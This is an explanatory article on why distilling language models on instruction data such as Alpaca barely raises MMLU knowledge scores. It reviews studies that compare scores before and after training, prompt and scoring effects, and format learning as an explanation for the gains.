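# Why distilling a language model on instruction data such as Alpaca may not raise knowledge scores such as MMLU

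## Distillation, the Alpaca data and the MMLU test

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. In the simplest version for language models, the teacher answers a large set of requests and the student trains on the text of the answers. Alpaca, a small model that researchers at Stanford University released in March 2023, made this method popular because it cost a few hundred dollars to make and answered everyday requests much as its teacher did. This kind of training has far less effect on scores on tests of academic knowledge. The best known of these tests is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

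Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show the pattern on newer models in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*. Their teacher and student were Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained the teacher on Tulu 3, a set of 939,000 instructions with answers, sampled five answers from it for each instruction, and trained the student on those. On InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's separate demands a response meets, the student scored 81.6 and the teacher 90.3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the student scored 34.64 and the teacher 57.37. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.65 on MMLU-Pro when trained on the original Tulu 3 answers without a teacher.

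Liu and colleagues take results like these to mean that little remains to distil once both models have trained on the same large dataset. That cannot be the whole story for MMLU-Pro, where the teacher kept a lead of almost 23 points. (Nor was the imitation of manner complete: on IFEval, a stricter test of following instructions, the student stayed 19 points behind.)

One possible reason the lead did not carry over is that the teacher's answers lack the facts. Another is that the student is too small to store them. The student may also have the facts as stored knowledge, meaning that it can produce them from its weights without looking them up, but fail to use them in the test. In that case, training can raise the score by elicitation, which makes a model use knowledge it already has without adding any.

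### Training on text and training on probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. The result is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the student's loss is

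$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{L} \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}),$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability and $y_{<n}$ stands for the answer up to that point. The sum usually runs over the answer only. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, for instance, mask out the prompt, so that the student learns to produce answers and gets no direct training on the requests.

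When the teacher wrote the answers, SFT becomes sequence-level distillation. The name comes from work on machine translation, *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), which had the teacher translate the whole training set and then trained the student on the translations. Averaged over prompts and over the answers a teacher might give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\sum_{n} \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\right].$$

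Logit distillation uses more of the teacher. At each position the student has to match the teacher's probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, including all those the teacher did not write:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\sum_{n} \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<n})}\right].$$

The inner sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL, which measures the distance between the two distributions, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and weights by the student's probabilities, $\sum_v p_S(v) \log [p_S(v)/p_T(v)]$. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two words, while the student puts 99% on one and 1% on the other. Forward KL is then about 1.61 and reverse KL about 0.64 (in natural-log units). Forward KL penalizes the student for giving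 low probability to words that are likely under the teacher, whereas reverse KL mainly penalizes it for giving high probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher.

Training on sampled text looks cruder than matching probabilities, but on average it pursues the same goal. For whole answers to a prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}[\log p_T(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}[\log p_S(y \mid x)].$$

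The first term depends only on the teacher, so changing the student does not affect it. The second term, including its minus sign, is the sequence-level loss, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Any change to the student that lowers this loss therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount, so SFT on text sampled from a teacher minimises forward KL in expectation. A dataset with one answer per prompt gives only a noisy estimate of that expectation, and if the teacher's sampling settings are altered, the student learns from the altered distribution.

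Both losses are averages over the prompts in the training set. They train the student to match the teacher on those prompts and do not directly train its answers to anything else. If no prompt leads the teacher to write about embryology, matching the teacher's probabilities instead of its words will add little embryology to the data.

The student can also write the text itself while the teacher supplies the target at each token, which is called on-policy distillation. It is often paired with reverse KL, and teacher-written text with forward KL, but *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that either kind of text can be used with either divergence when the full probabilities are available. Often only the teacher's text is available. *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls a method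 white-box if it needs access to the teacher's internals and black-box if it needs only the outputs. Distillation on the Alpaca data is black-box.

### How Alpaca was made

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) aimed to make an instruction-following model that a university could afford to build and study. They used LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, as the student and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher. The teacher wrote both the instructions and the answers, using a method adapted from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022).

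Self-Instruct starts with a pool of 175 human-written tasks. At each step, a program draws eight instructions from the pool and shows them to a language model as examples for writing new ones. Once the pool contains model-written instructions, two of the eight are model-written and six are human-written. A new instruction joins the pool only if its wording differs enough from every instruction already there. The model then writes an input for the task, if needed, and an answer.

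The method originally used no stronger teacher. GPT-3 was trained on data it had generated itself, and its score for overlap with reference answers on a set of unseen language tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. GPT-3 had produced all of that data except the seed tasks, so the rise must have come almost entirely from eliciting abilities it already had. Before this training, GPT-3 tended to write irrelevant, repetitive text and fail to stop.

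According to the notes Stanford published with the code, Alpaca changed the Self-Instruct method in several ways. The teacher model wrote twenty instructions at a time, which cut the cost, and only one example per instruction, where Self-Instruct had allowed several. This produced 52,002 examples for under $500. About 40% of them include an input, such as an article to summarise, which supplies much of the content of the answer. The 7B student trained on the set for three epochs, and an initial run took three hours on eight GPUs.

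Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which was which, on requests from the Self-Instruct evaluation set, which covers matters like email writing, social media and productivity tools. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With only 179 decided comparisons, its true share of wins could plausibly lie between 43% and 58%, so the result supports no finer conclusion than that the two models were about equal. Taori and colleagues also report that Alpaca invents facts more readily than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

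### What the examples contain

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) reprint some Alpaca examples that they chose to illustrate high and low quality. These are not a random sample, but they give a fair idea of the material.

One instruction is to check whether the capital of France is London, and the answer gives Paris instead, a fact that will have appeared many times in a base model's pretraining data. Another is to translate "Bonne chance" into English. The answer, "Good luck", is of little help in an exam on virology or contract law. A third, the closest of the three to textbook material, is to compare commercial and investment banks. The answer includes the fact that investment banks trade securities and take no deposits from the general public, which could help with a finance question, but this is introductory material that probably appears many times in web pretraining data.

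The question in the last example is whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable. The teacher's answer, "Animal: No, it's a vegetable", teaches only an obvious fact. The example also shows how uncertain judgements of this data can be. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade every example for accuracy, and it gave this one 2 out of 5, with the explanation that the answer had called the banana an animal. Only 9,229 of the 52,002 examples scored 4.5 or more. Some of the rest contain errors, while others, including the answer about banks, lost marks for lack of detail.

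All of these answers show the model how to respond to a request, keep to the point and stop when done. They include facts only when the request happens to call for them.

The quantity of text is small too. Wang, Ivison and colleagues give an average answer length of 64.6 for Alpaca. Reading that as tokens, the dataset holds

$$52{,}002 \times 64.6 \approx 3.4 \text{ million answer tokens.}$$

LLaMA 7B was pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens, or roughly 300,000 for every answer token in Alpaca. Three passes over the Alpaca data bring the ratio to about 100,000 to one. The blind comparison suggests that a small amount of concentrated training late in the process can still change a model's behaviour substantially. But 3.4 million tokens of everyday answers are a very small source of new facts compared with a trillion tokens of general text. How much more the student could have stored is a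 separate question that depends on its parameters.

### What MMLU tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to measure knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. Students collected its 15,908 questions from freely available sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and for graduate admissions tests. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. One anatomy question is "What is the embryological origin of the hyoid bone?" The four options are all pharyngeal arches, which are ridges of tissue in the neck region of an embryo: (A) the first arch, (B) the first and second, (C) the second, and (D) the second and third.

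The right answer is D. A reader who has never learned this can do little except guess, and guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%, the chance level.

In the original MMLU procedure, the prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved questions as examples, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as its choice, instead of having it write out an answer. A model therefore needs both the fact and the ability to match it to the right letter, so the format itself can affect the score. Mathematics and physics questions often need calculation rather than recall alone. Paid online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 90%.

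MMLU-Pro, from 2024, has up to ten options per question, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to about 10%. It also has more questions that need several steps of reasoning, and models usually write out their working before they answer.

Alpaca's content seems to matter more than its size for MMLU scores. An explanation of 65 tokens for each of the 14,079 test questions would take about 0.9 million tokens, a little over a quarter of Alpaca's answer text. Training on the test questions would invalidate the test, but a dataset of Alpaca's size has room for a good deal of exam material. Alpaca is broad data, made of teacher answers to general user requests. Targeted data, made of teacher answers to the kind of question being tested, can have a very different effect at the same length.

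### Which scores to compare

Reports on distillation use "improvement" to mean several different things. Testing whether training on a teacher's answers added anything requires comparing the student's scores before and after that training. Wang, Ivison and colleagues do this for LLaMA 13B, whose MMLU score rose from 42.3 to 45.0 after training on Alpaca.

Comparing a student with its teacher shows how far the student still has to go, not how much it gained from distillation. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 23-point gap between student and teacher on MMLU-Pro reflects differences in size and pretraining as well as any effect of distillation. The gap can remain large after a student gains ten points, or be small without any gain if the student started close to its teacher.

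When a model has been pruned before distillation, its score should also be compared with the original model's. Engineers prune a model by removing layers, attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) or neurons, and then often use distillation to recover the lost performance. If pruning lowered a model's score from 60 to 30 and distillation raised it to 50, the final score would be 20 points above the pruned model's but 10 below the original's. The 20-point gain would not show that the pruned model had learned anything the original lacked.

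Some student models are pretrained separately from their teachers, while others start with weights copied from them. LLaMA 7B was pretrained separately, at a different company from its teacher's, so in the Alpaca experiment it could learn from text-davinci-003 only through those 3.4 million tokens. DistilBERT, an older and much smaller language model that Yang and colleagues describe, started with weights copied from its teacher, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, but the copied weights gave it part of what it needed before distillation began.

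## Test scores before and after training on Alpaca and similar data

The view that a student model learns its teacher's style but little of its knowledge goes back to May 2023, two months after Alpaca's release. At the time, several groups were reporting that cheaply trained models nearly matched ChatGPT. The developers of Vicuna, a small model trained on ChatGPT conversations, estimated that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) checked such claims by testing models before and after training on ChatGPT's answers.

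### Students of ChatGPT in 2023

The student models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. The broad training data combined about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. In a sample of 50 from ShareGPT, 31% were requests for a piece of writing, 16% were general questions and another 16% were requests for code. The training runs used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, so the largest used about 40 times as much text as Alpaca's answers contain.

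Crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three of the 71 workers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the rating. About 70% of the students' answers were rated equal to ChatGPT's or better.

The students did much worse on standard tests. Gudibande and colleagues tested them on MMLU with five solved questions in the prompt (five-shot), a programming test called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for short facts found in Wikipedia. Training on broad data raised none of these scores and lowered some, and adding more of it did not help. The researchers show the MMLU and HumanEval results only as curves, but they give figures for Natural Questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

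| Student | Before training | After broad data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The researchers built the targeted data from ten question-and-answer pairs in the validation part of Natural Questions, which is separate from the test questions. One pair asks for the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). They showed ChatGPT five pairs at a time and had it write similar but distinct ones, with answers of a few words, until they had 6,000. Training on this data closed 5 of the 14 points between the 7B model and ChatGPT, and 7 of the 11 points for the 13B model.

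The drop after broad training probably overstates how much the students forgot. Natural Questions is scored by exact match with a reference answer, so a student that has learned to reply in conversational paragraphs could lose the point even when its reply contains the right answer. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the tests.

The same caution applies to the gain. The 6,000 pairs contained facts, but they also taught the student to give short answers, which can raise a score without adding knowledge. The larger student gained more from the same data, as one would expect if the base model already stored some of the additional right answers, but two models are too few to settle this. It is also unclear how much help the base models had with the format, because the researchers describe the test as three-shot in one place and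 zero-shot in another.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that ChatGPT had learned far more from pretraining than LLaMA had, and that imitation data about a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus could not make up the difference. It suggests that fine-tuning on this scale mostly draws out what a model has already learned.

They also list three things that could change their conclusions. ChatGPT, the teacher, may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would inflate its scores. They used only supervised training on the teacher's outputs, although a teacher can also supply feedback for reinforcement learning. They also collected their data by simple methods, and a more selective approach might have worked better. Inflated ChatGPT scores would make the gap between teacher and student look too large, but would not affect the comparison of a student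 with its own base model. The other two limit how far the result extends to other kinds of distillation.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

Within weeks, a larger comparison showed that the effect on MMLU depends heavily on the dataset. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B separately on twelve instruction datasets, some written by people and some by other models. The table gives results for five of them, and its last column shows how often GPT-4, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher.

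| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, five-shot | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 46.4 | not tested |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 46.9 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 47.1 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 47.7 | 70.5% |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 3.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 32.1 | 5.0% |

Training on Alpaca raised the zero-shot MMLU score by 2.7 points, or about 380 more correct answers. With five solved questions in the prompt, the gain shrank to half a point, or about 70 answers. Adding those five questions to the base model's prompt raised its score by 4.1 points, more than Alpaca training did, without changing its weights. A few examples in the prompt seem to supply much of what Alpaca contributed at this size just as well.

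The 7B model gained more. After training on Alpaca, its zero-shot score rose from 31.5 to 41.6 and its five-shot score from 33.8 to 40.0. The trained model scored slightly below the untrained 13B model. Five examples in the prompt did not replace the training here, since the untrained model reached only 33.8 with them, while the trained model scored 41.6 without them. This is the strongest result in Alpaca's favour, but it doesn't show whether the model learned new facts or became better at using the ones it had.

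The same training had the opposite effect on a test of recall, the closed-book version of TydiQA, in which the model has to write out answers to factual questions without a passage to consult. Alpaca lowered the 13B model's score from 11.5 to 7.9 and the 7B model's from 9.0 to 7.3. Part of the loss may come from training on mostly English text, since TydiQA covers eleven languages, and long-winded answers also lose marks. Still, if Alpaca had added a useful amount of general knowledge, one might expect some sign of it when the model has to produce a fact rather than choose from listed answers.

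Flan V2, the dataset that led to the best MMLU score, is a collection of existing language tasks with human-written instructions, not text generated by a teacher model. Many of the tasks are multiple-choice, like MMLU.

At the other end of the range, the Self-Instruct data lowered the 13B model's score by almost 12 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the poor quality of the data, which the original GPT-3 generated. They may be right, but the same data raised the 7B model's zero-shot score from 31.5 to 35.6. The facts in the data can't easily explain why one score fell and the other rose.

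Wang and colleagues were more hopeful about imitation than Gudibande and colleagues. They argued that, since some datasets did much better than others, imitation could bring significant gains if the data covered a wide enough range of skills and domains. Test format explains most of the apparent conflict between their ShareGPT result and the earlier study, where training on data made up mostly of ShareGPT conversations left MMLU scores about the same. Gudibande and colleagues tested five-shot, and Wang and colleagues found that ShareGPT added only 1.3 points in that format, compared with 7.0 zero-shot.

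### Why the raters missed the gap

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the students came to resemble ChatGPT in form by comparing their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. Because ChatGPT can answer the same request differently each time, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on the similarity a student could reach.

| Measure | Base LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
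|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The students picked up the authoritative tone within the first 20 million tokens of training, and by the end they used lists almost as predictably as ChatGPT. The measures in the table do not depend on whether an answer is true.

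One example shows how this can mislead a reader. The researchers asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE. Both are methods for training a model by trial and error. The student wrote an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT did. Its list included the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. The researchers judged the answer completely inaccurate. A crowd worker without a background in machine learning would have needed some time to find that out, and the workers only had to choose which answer was better overall.

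When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the same answers, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for GPT-4's ratings. Across their 13B students, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred correlated strongly (0.96) with the average number of different tokens in an answer. The student trained on Flan V2, whose answers average only about 31 tokens, had the best MMLU score, but GPT-4 preferred its answers least often.

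GPT4-Alpaca allows an even cleaner comparison, because it keeps Alpaca's requests and replaces the answers with longer ones from GPT-4. Switching to the better teacher raised the share of preferred answers from 21.9% to 63.1%, but raised the five-shot MMLU score by only 0.2 points.

People can judge answers better when they take the time to check them. Wang and colleagues recruited 18 researchers and university students, encouraged them to look things up, and asked them to rate each answer on its own as acceptable if it met the request without significant errors. Those tested included a 7B model trained on a mixture of human-written and model-written data, and a 65B model trained only on human-written data. GPT-4 preferred the 7B model's answers to those of text-davinci-003 48.6% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the 65B model. But the human judges found the 65B model's answers acceptable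 more often, and it also scored higher on zero-shot MMLU, at 60.4 against 44.8.

### What a better base model adds

Training on Alpaca raises MMLU scores much less than changing the base model does. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaMA 13B scored 42.3 on zero-shot MMLU, and 45.0 after training on Alpaca. LLaMA 2 13B, which has the same number of parameters but which Meta pretrained on 2 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, scored 52.0 without any instruction training. LLaMA 65B, also without instruction training, scored 58.7. Gudibande and colleagues also found that larger base models brought steady improvement, while more imitation data did not. They concluded that developers of open models would do better to work on pretraining.

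Instruction training also raises MMLU less when the base model is better. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA models on a mixture of seven datasets, including GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT. Zero-shot MMLU rose by 13.3 points for the 7B model, 7.0 for 13B, 3.1 for 30B and 0.5 for 65B. It rose by 0.3 points for LLaMA 2 13B.

This pattern fits elicitation better than the transfer of facts. Every student was trained on the same mixture, and a 65B model should be able to store at least as many of its facts as a 7B model. But the larger models may already have contained most of those facts, so the pattern alone does not rule out some transfer to the smaller ones.

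### Repeats on newer models

If elicitation accounts for most of the gains, base models that already handle multiple-choice questions well should gain almost nothing. The best before-and-after test of this is in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025), which tested the effect of errors in training instructions and used training on clean instructions as a comparison. The training data combined GPT4-Alpaca with two other sets, for a total of 122,806 examples. The study used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

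On five-shot MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.3 both before and after training, Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 65.8, and Qwen2.5 72B went from 85.7 to 85.8. Only Llama 3.1 70B improved noticeably, from 75.8 to 78.1. It is unclear whether GPT-4's answers caused that gain, because one of the other two training sets was Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of existing language tasks. In the five-shot tests by Wang and colleagues, training on a version of that collection alone raised LLaMA 13B from 46.4 to 50.3.

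Alajrami and colleagues also trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on GPT4-Alpaca alone, shuffling the words of the instructions to different degrees. MMLU scores fell from 65.8 to between 64.4 and 64.8. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 33.5% to about 60%.

At least part of this second improvement seems to come from more cautious answers rather than a gain in knowledge. Wang and colleagues report the two parts of the TruthfulQA score separately. When they trained LLaMA 13B on GPT4-Alpaca, the share of truthful answers rose from roughly 30% to 69%, but the share of informative answers fell from over 95% to 87.5%.

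*Direction or Magnitude?* (2026), a paper on efficient training methods, provides a less direct check because it reports scores only from after training. After three passes over GPT4-Alpaca, Qwen2.5 7B scored 74.5 on five-shot MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.9, and Gemma 3 1B scored 26.3, which is close to chance. The Qwen score is almost the same as the 74.3 that Alajrami and colleagues measured for the model before instruction training.

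The method of training made little difference. Adjusting all of Qwen's weights gave a score of 74.5, and adjusting only about 400,000 parameters, about 0.005% of the total, gave 74.6. So few parameters have little room for new facts, so if full training had stored many facts useful for the exam, it should have scored higher.

Some newer studies found flat scores, but *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) found that training on Alpaca generally raised scores across a dozen tests that included MMLU. The study trained more than 1,000 models from twelve base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ten datasets and mostly 1,000 examples from each. It presents the results as heat maps, so the size of the effect on MMLU is unclear.

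Several details of this study suggest that training elicited knowledge the base model already had. Harada and colleagues tested mainly zero-shot, where the earlier gains had also been largest. Low perplexity was the best predictor of improvement, ahead of the training text's similarity to the test. Low perplexity means that the base model could already predict the text well, so the text is unlikely to contain much that the model does not know. Students trained on 20,000 examples also did not consistently beat those trained on 1,000.

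The study also shows that the form of the data matters. Harada and colleagues trained on a version of the FLAN tasks that leaves out the answer options, and most scores fell. But Wang and colleagues had achieved their best MMLU result with Flan V2, which comes from the same family of tasks.

Even training on MMLU's own training questions may add little once a model is familiar with the format. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) reports that this training raised Llama 2 13B's score from 53.13 to 53.62 and Gemma 7B's by 0.76 points. The paper explains the small gains by saying that MMLU mostly tests separate facts, so what a model learns from the training questions helps little with the test questions. If that is right, a dataset has to contain the particular facts tested, not just cover the same subjects. Alpaca meets that condition less well than MMLU's training questions do.

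In 2026 tests of student models trained on other models' answers to Alpaca requests, MMLU scores mostly held, while scores on problems that need long mathematical reasoning often fell. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in instruction-tuned models more generally. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, base models outperformed their instruction-tuned versions when the prompt contained no solved examples, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. These results concern reasoning rather than stored facts, so a steady MMLU score doesn't guarantee that training preserved the student's other abilities.

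### Matching probabilities on the Alpaca data

The students so far learned from text, but a PyTorch case study used logit distillation, from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 1B, on a cleaned version of Alpaca. Half of the student's loss came from the ordinary next-token loss on the Alpaca answers and half from the forward KL to the teacher's probabilities. The developers first fine-tuned the teacher on the same data because they found that this made it a better teacher.

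They tested on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. They did not run MMLU. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B student before training | 43.8 | 45.2 | 55.4 |
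| 1B student after SFT alone | 44.9 | 46.0 | 55.3 |
| 1B student after distillation | 44.8 | 46.0 | 55.7 |
| 8B teacher, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 60.3 | 77.9 |

Distillation changed the student's score by a point or less on each test, and the teacher's probabilities added almost nothing beyond SFT. On CommonsenseQA, the student remained 22 points behind the teacher. Training on the teacher's probabilities alone, without the next-token loss, raised CommonsenseQA slightly, to 57.2. Fine-tuning the student before distilling raised TruthfulQA to 47.1 but lowered CommonsenseQA to 52.3.

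Both models in this test, however, were instruction-tuned versions, so the 1B model had already learned how to answer requests before it saw any Alpaca data. Meta had also pruned Llama 3.2 1B from a larger model and then trained it using the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The student had therefore already learned from the same 8B teacher on a much larger body of text, and it may well have learned then whatever it could easily learn from that teacher's probabilities.

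## What a change in an MMLU score measures

To get an MMLU question right, a model normally has to hold the relevant fact, recognise the right option and give its letter. A higher score can come from an improvement in any of these.

Some models find the right answer but don't give its letter. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, MANCELLE-3B, whose early versions replied to multiple-choice questions with a paragraph that contained the right answer, even when told to reply with just a letter. The developers added training examples that list several statements, each with a letter, and ask which letter belongs to one of them. A model can answer these without knowing any subject, but training on them could still raise its MMLU score.

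Choosing an option and naming its letter also seem to be separate steps inside a model. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the winning option from the activations of a 3B Llama model and an 8B Qwen model. They then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in the same order. Just after the last option, the classifiers could still read the winning option's position from the middle layers, but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in later layers, close to the point where the model answers.

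### Chance level and sampling error

Only the points above the 25% chance level are evidence of knowledge. A student that scores 40% under a teacher that scores 80% keeps half of the raw score, but only 15 of the teacher's 55 points above chance, or 27%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

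By this estimate, the student answers 20% of the questions from knowledge and the teacher 73%. The estimate is rough because a model can often rule out an option or two without having learned the answer.

LLaMA 7B made the largest gain from Alpaca, most likely because it already held many of the answers but could not use them in the test before the training. Its zero-shot MMLU score rose from 31.5 to 41.6, which would mean a rise in $k$ from about 9% to 22% under the same correction. If new facts accounted for all of that rise, 3.4 million tokens of everyday answers would have added more exam knowledge than pretraining on a trillion tokens did.

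Small changes can also be noise. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 questions and a score near 50%, one standard error is about 3.5 points. With the full test of about 14,000 questions, it is about 0.4. The difference between two independent scores has a larger error, about 0.6 points on the full test and 5 points on 200 questions. The 2.7-point gain of LLaMA 13B from Alpaca is therefore too large to put down to the choice of questions, while its five-shot gain of half a point could easily be noise. A study that tested on only 200 questions would probably have missed both. (The error is usually smaller when both versions of a model answer the same questions, because they agree on many of them.)

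Using more questions does not remove the effect of the prompt. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tried four versions of a prompt with small changes in punctuation, wording and solved examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, a 1B model's score ranged from 37.6 to 40.4, a spread as large as Alpaca's effect on LLaMA 13B. Most other differences were smaller. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) shuffled the contents of the options while keeping the letters in their usual order, and found that this can lower scores. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same prompt and option order both times.

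### Scoring the letter and scoring the answer text

Cloze scoring avoids answer letters by appending each option's text to the question separately and selecting the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The options never appear together in the prompt, so their order cannot affect the result. Longer answers tend to receive lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so for MMLU Gu and colleagues divide each answer's log-probability by its number of characters.

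They tested 15 base models both ways, with five solved questions in the prompt. The table gives the MMLU scores for nine of them.

| Base model | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| OLMo 7B | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| OLMo 7B, April 2024 version | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.8 | 47.6 |
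| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Pythia scores near chance when it is scored on answer letters, but almost 13 points above chance when it is scored on answer text. The two versions of OLMo 7B differ by 26 points on letters but by only 2 on answer text, so most of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer by letter. The newer version seems to have learned this partway through pretraining. Its letter score stayed at chance for about the first 400 billion tokens, while its text score was already rising.

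Cloze scores also depend on things other than knowledge. The method cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and a model can assign a low probability to the exact wording of an answer even if it has learned the fact. This would help explain why Llama 3 70B scores 19 points lower by text than by letter. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each model both ways and keeping the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo model, follows the same rule. Under this rule, learning to use letters does not raise a model's reported score until its letter score exceeds its text score.

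The table also shows that no fixed size separates models that can use letters from those that cannot. StableLM 2 scores well above chance with 1.6 billion parameters, while Falcon stays near chance with 7 billion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, point to pretraining data as an explanation. StableLM's developers had rewritten some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering, and the developers of the newer OLMo had mixed in instruction data.

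To test this explanation, researchers compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones. The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers scored the answer text. It also disappeared when they first trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. That training raised many older models from chance to well above it, while newer models gained little.

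This training also let smaller models score above chance. Before it, the older models' scores began to rise at around the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, they began to rise at around the scale of Pythia 410M, which took about a seventeenth of the computation to pretrain. The questions may have taught the models some facts, but that would not explain why the newer models' lead depended on the scoring method.

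### Format learning as an explanation of the gains

Instruction training can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B (which Gu and colleagues list as 6.7B) on their mixture of seven datasets, and its zero-shot MMLU score rose from 25.8, about chance level, to 34.8. But the base model had already scored 37.7 in Gu and colleagues' cloze test. The 9-point gain could therefore come entirely from learning to give the letter of the answer the model already ranked highest, without learning any new facts.

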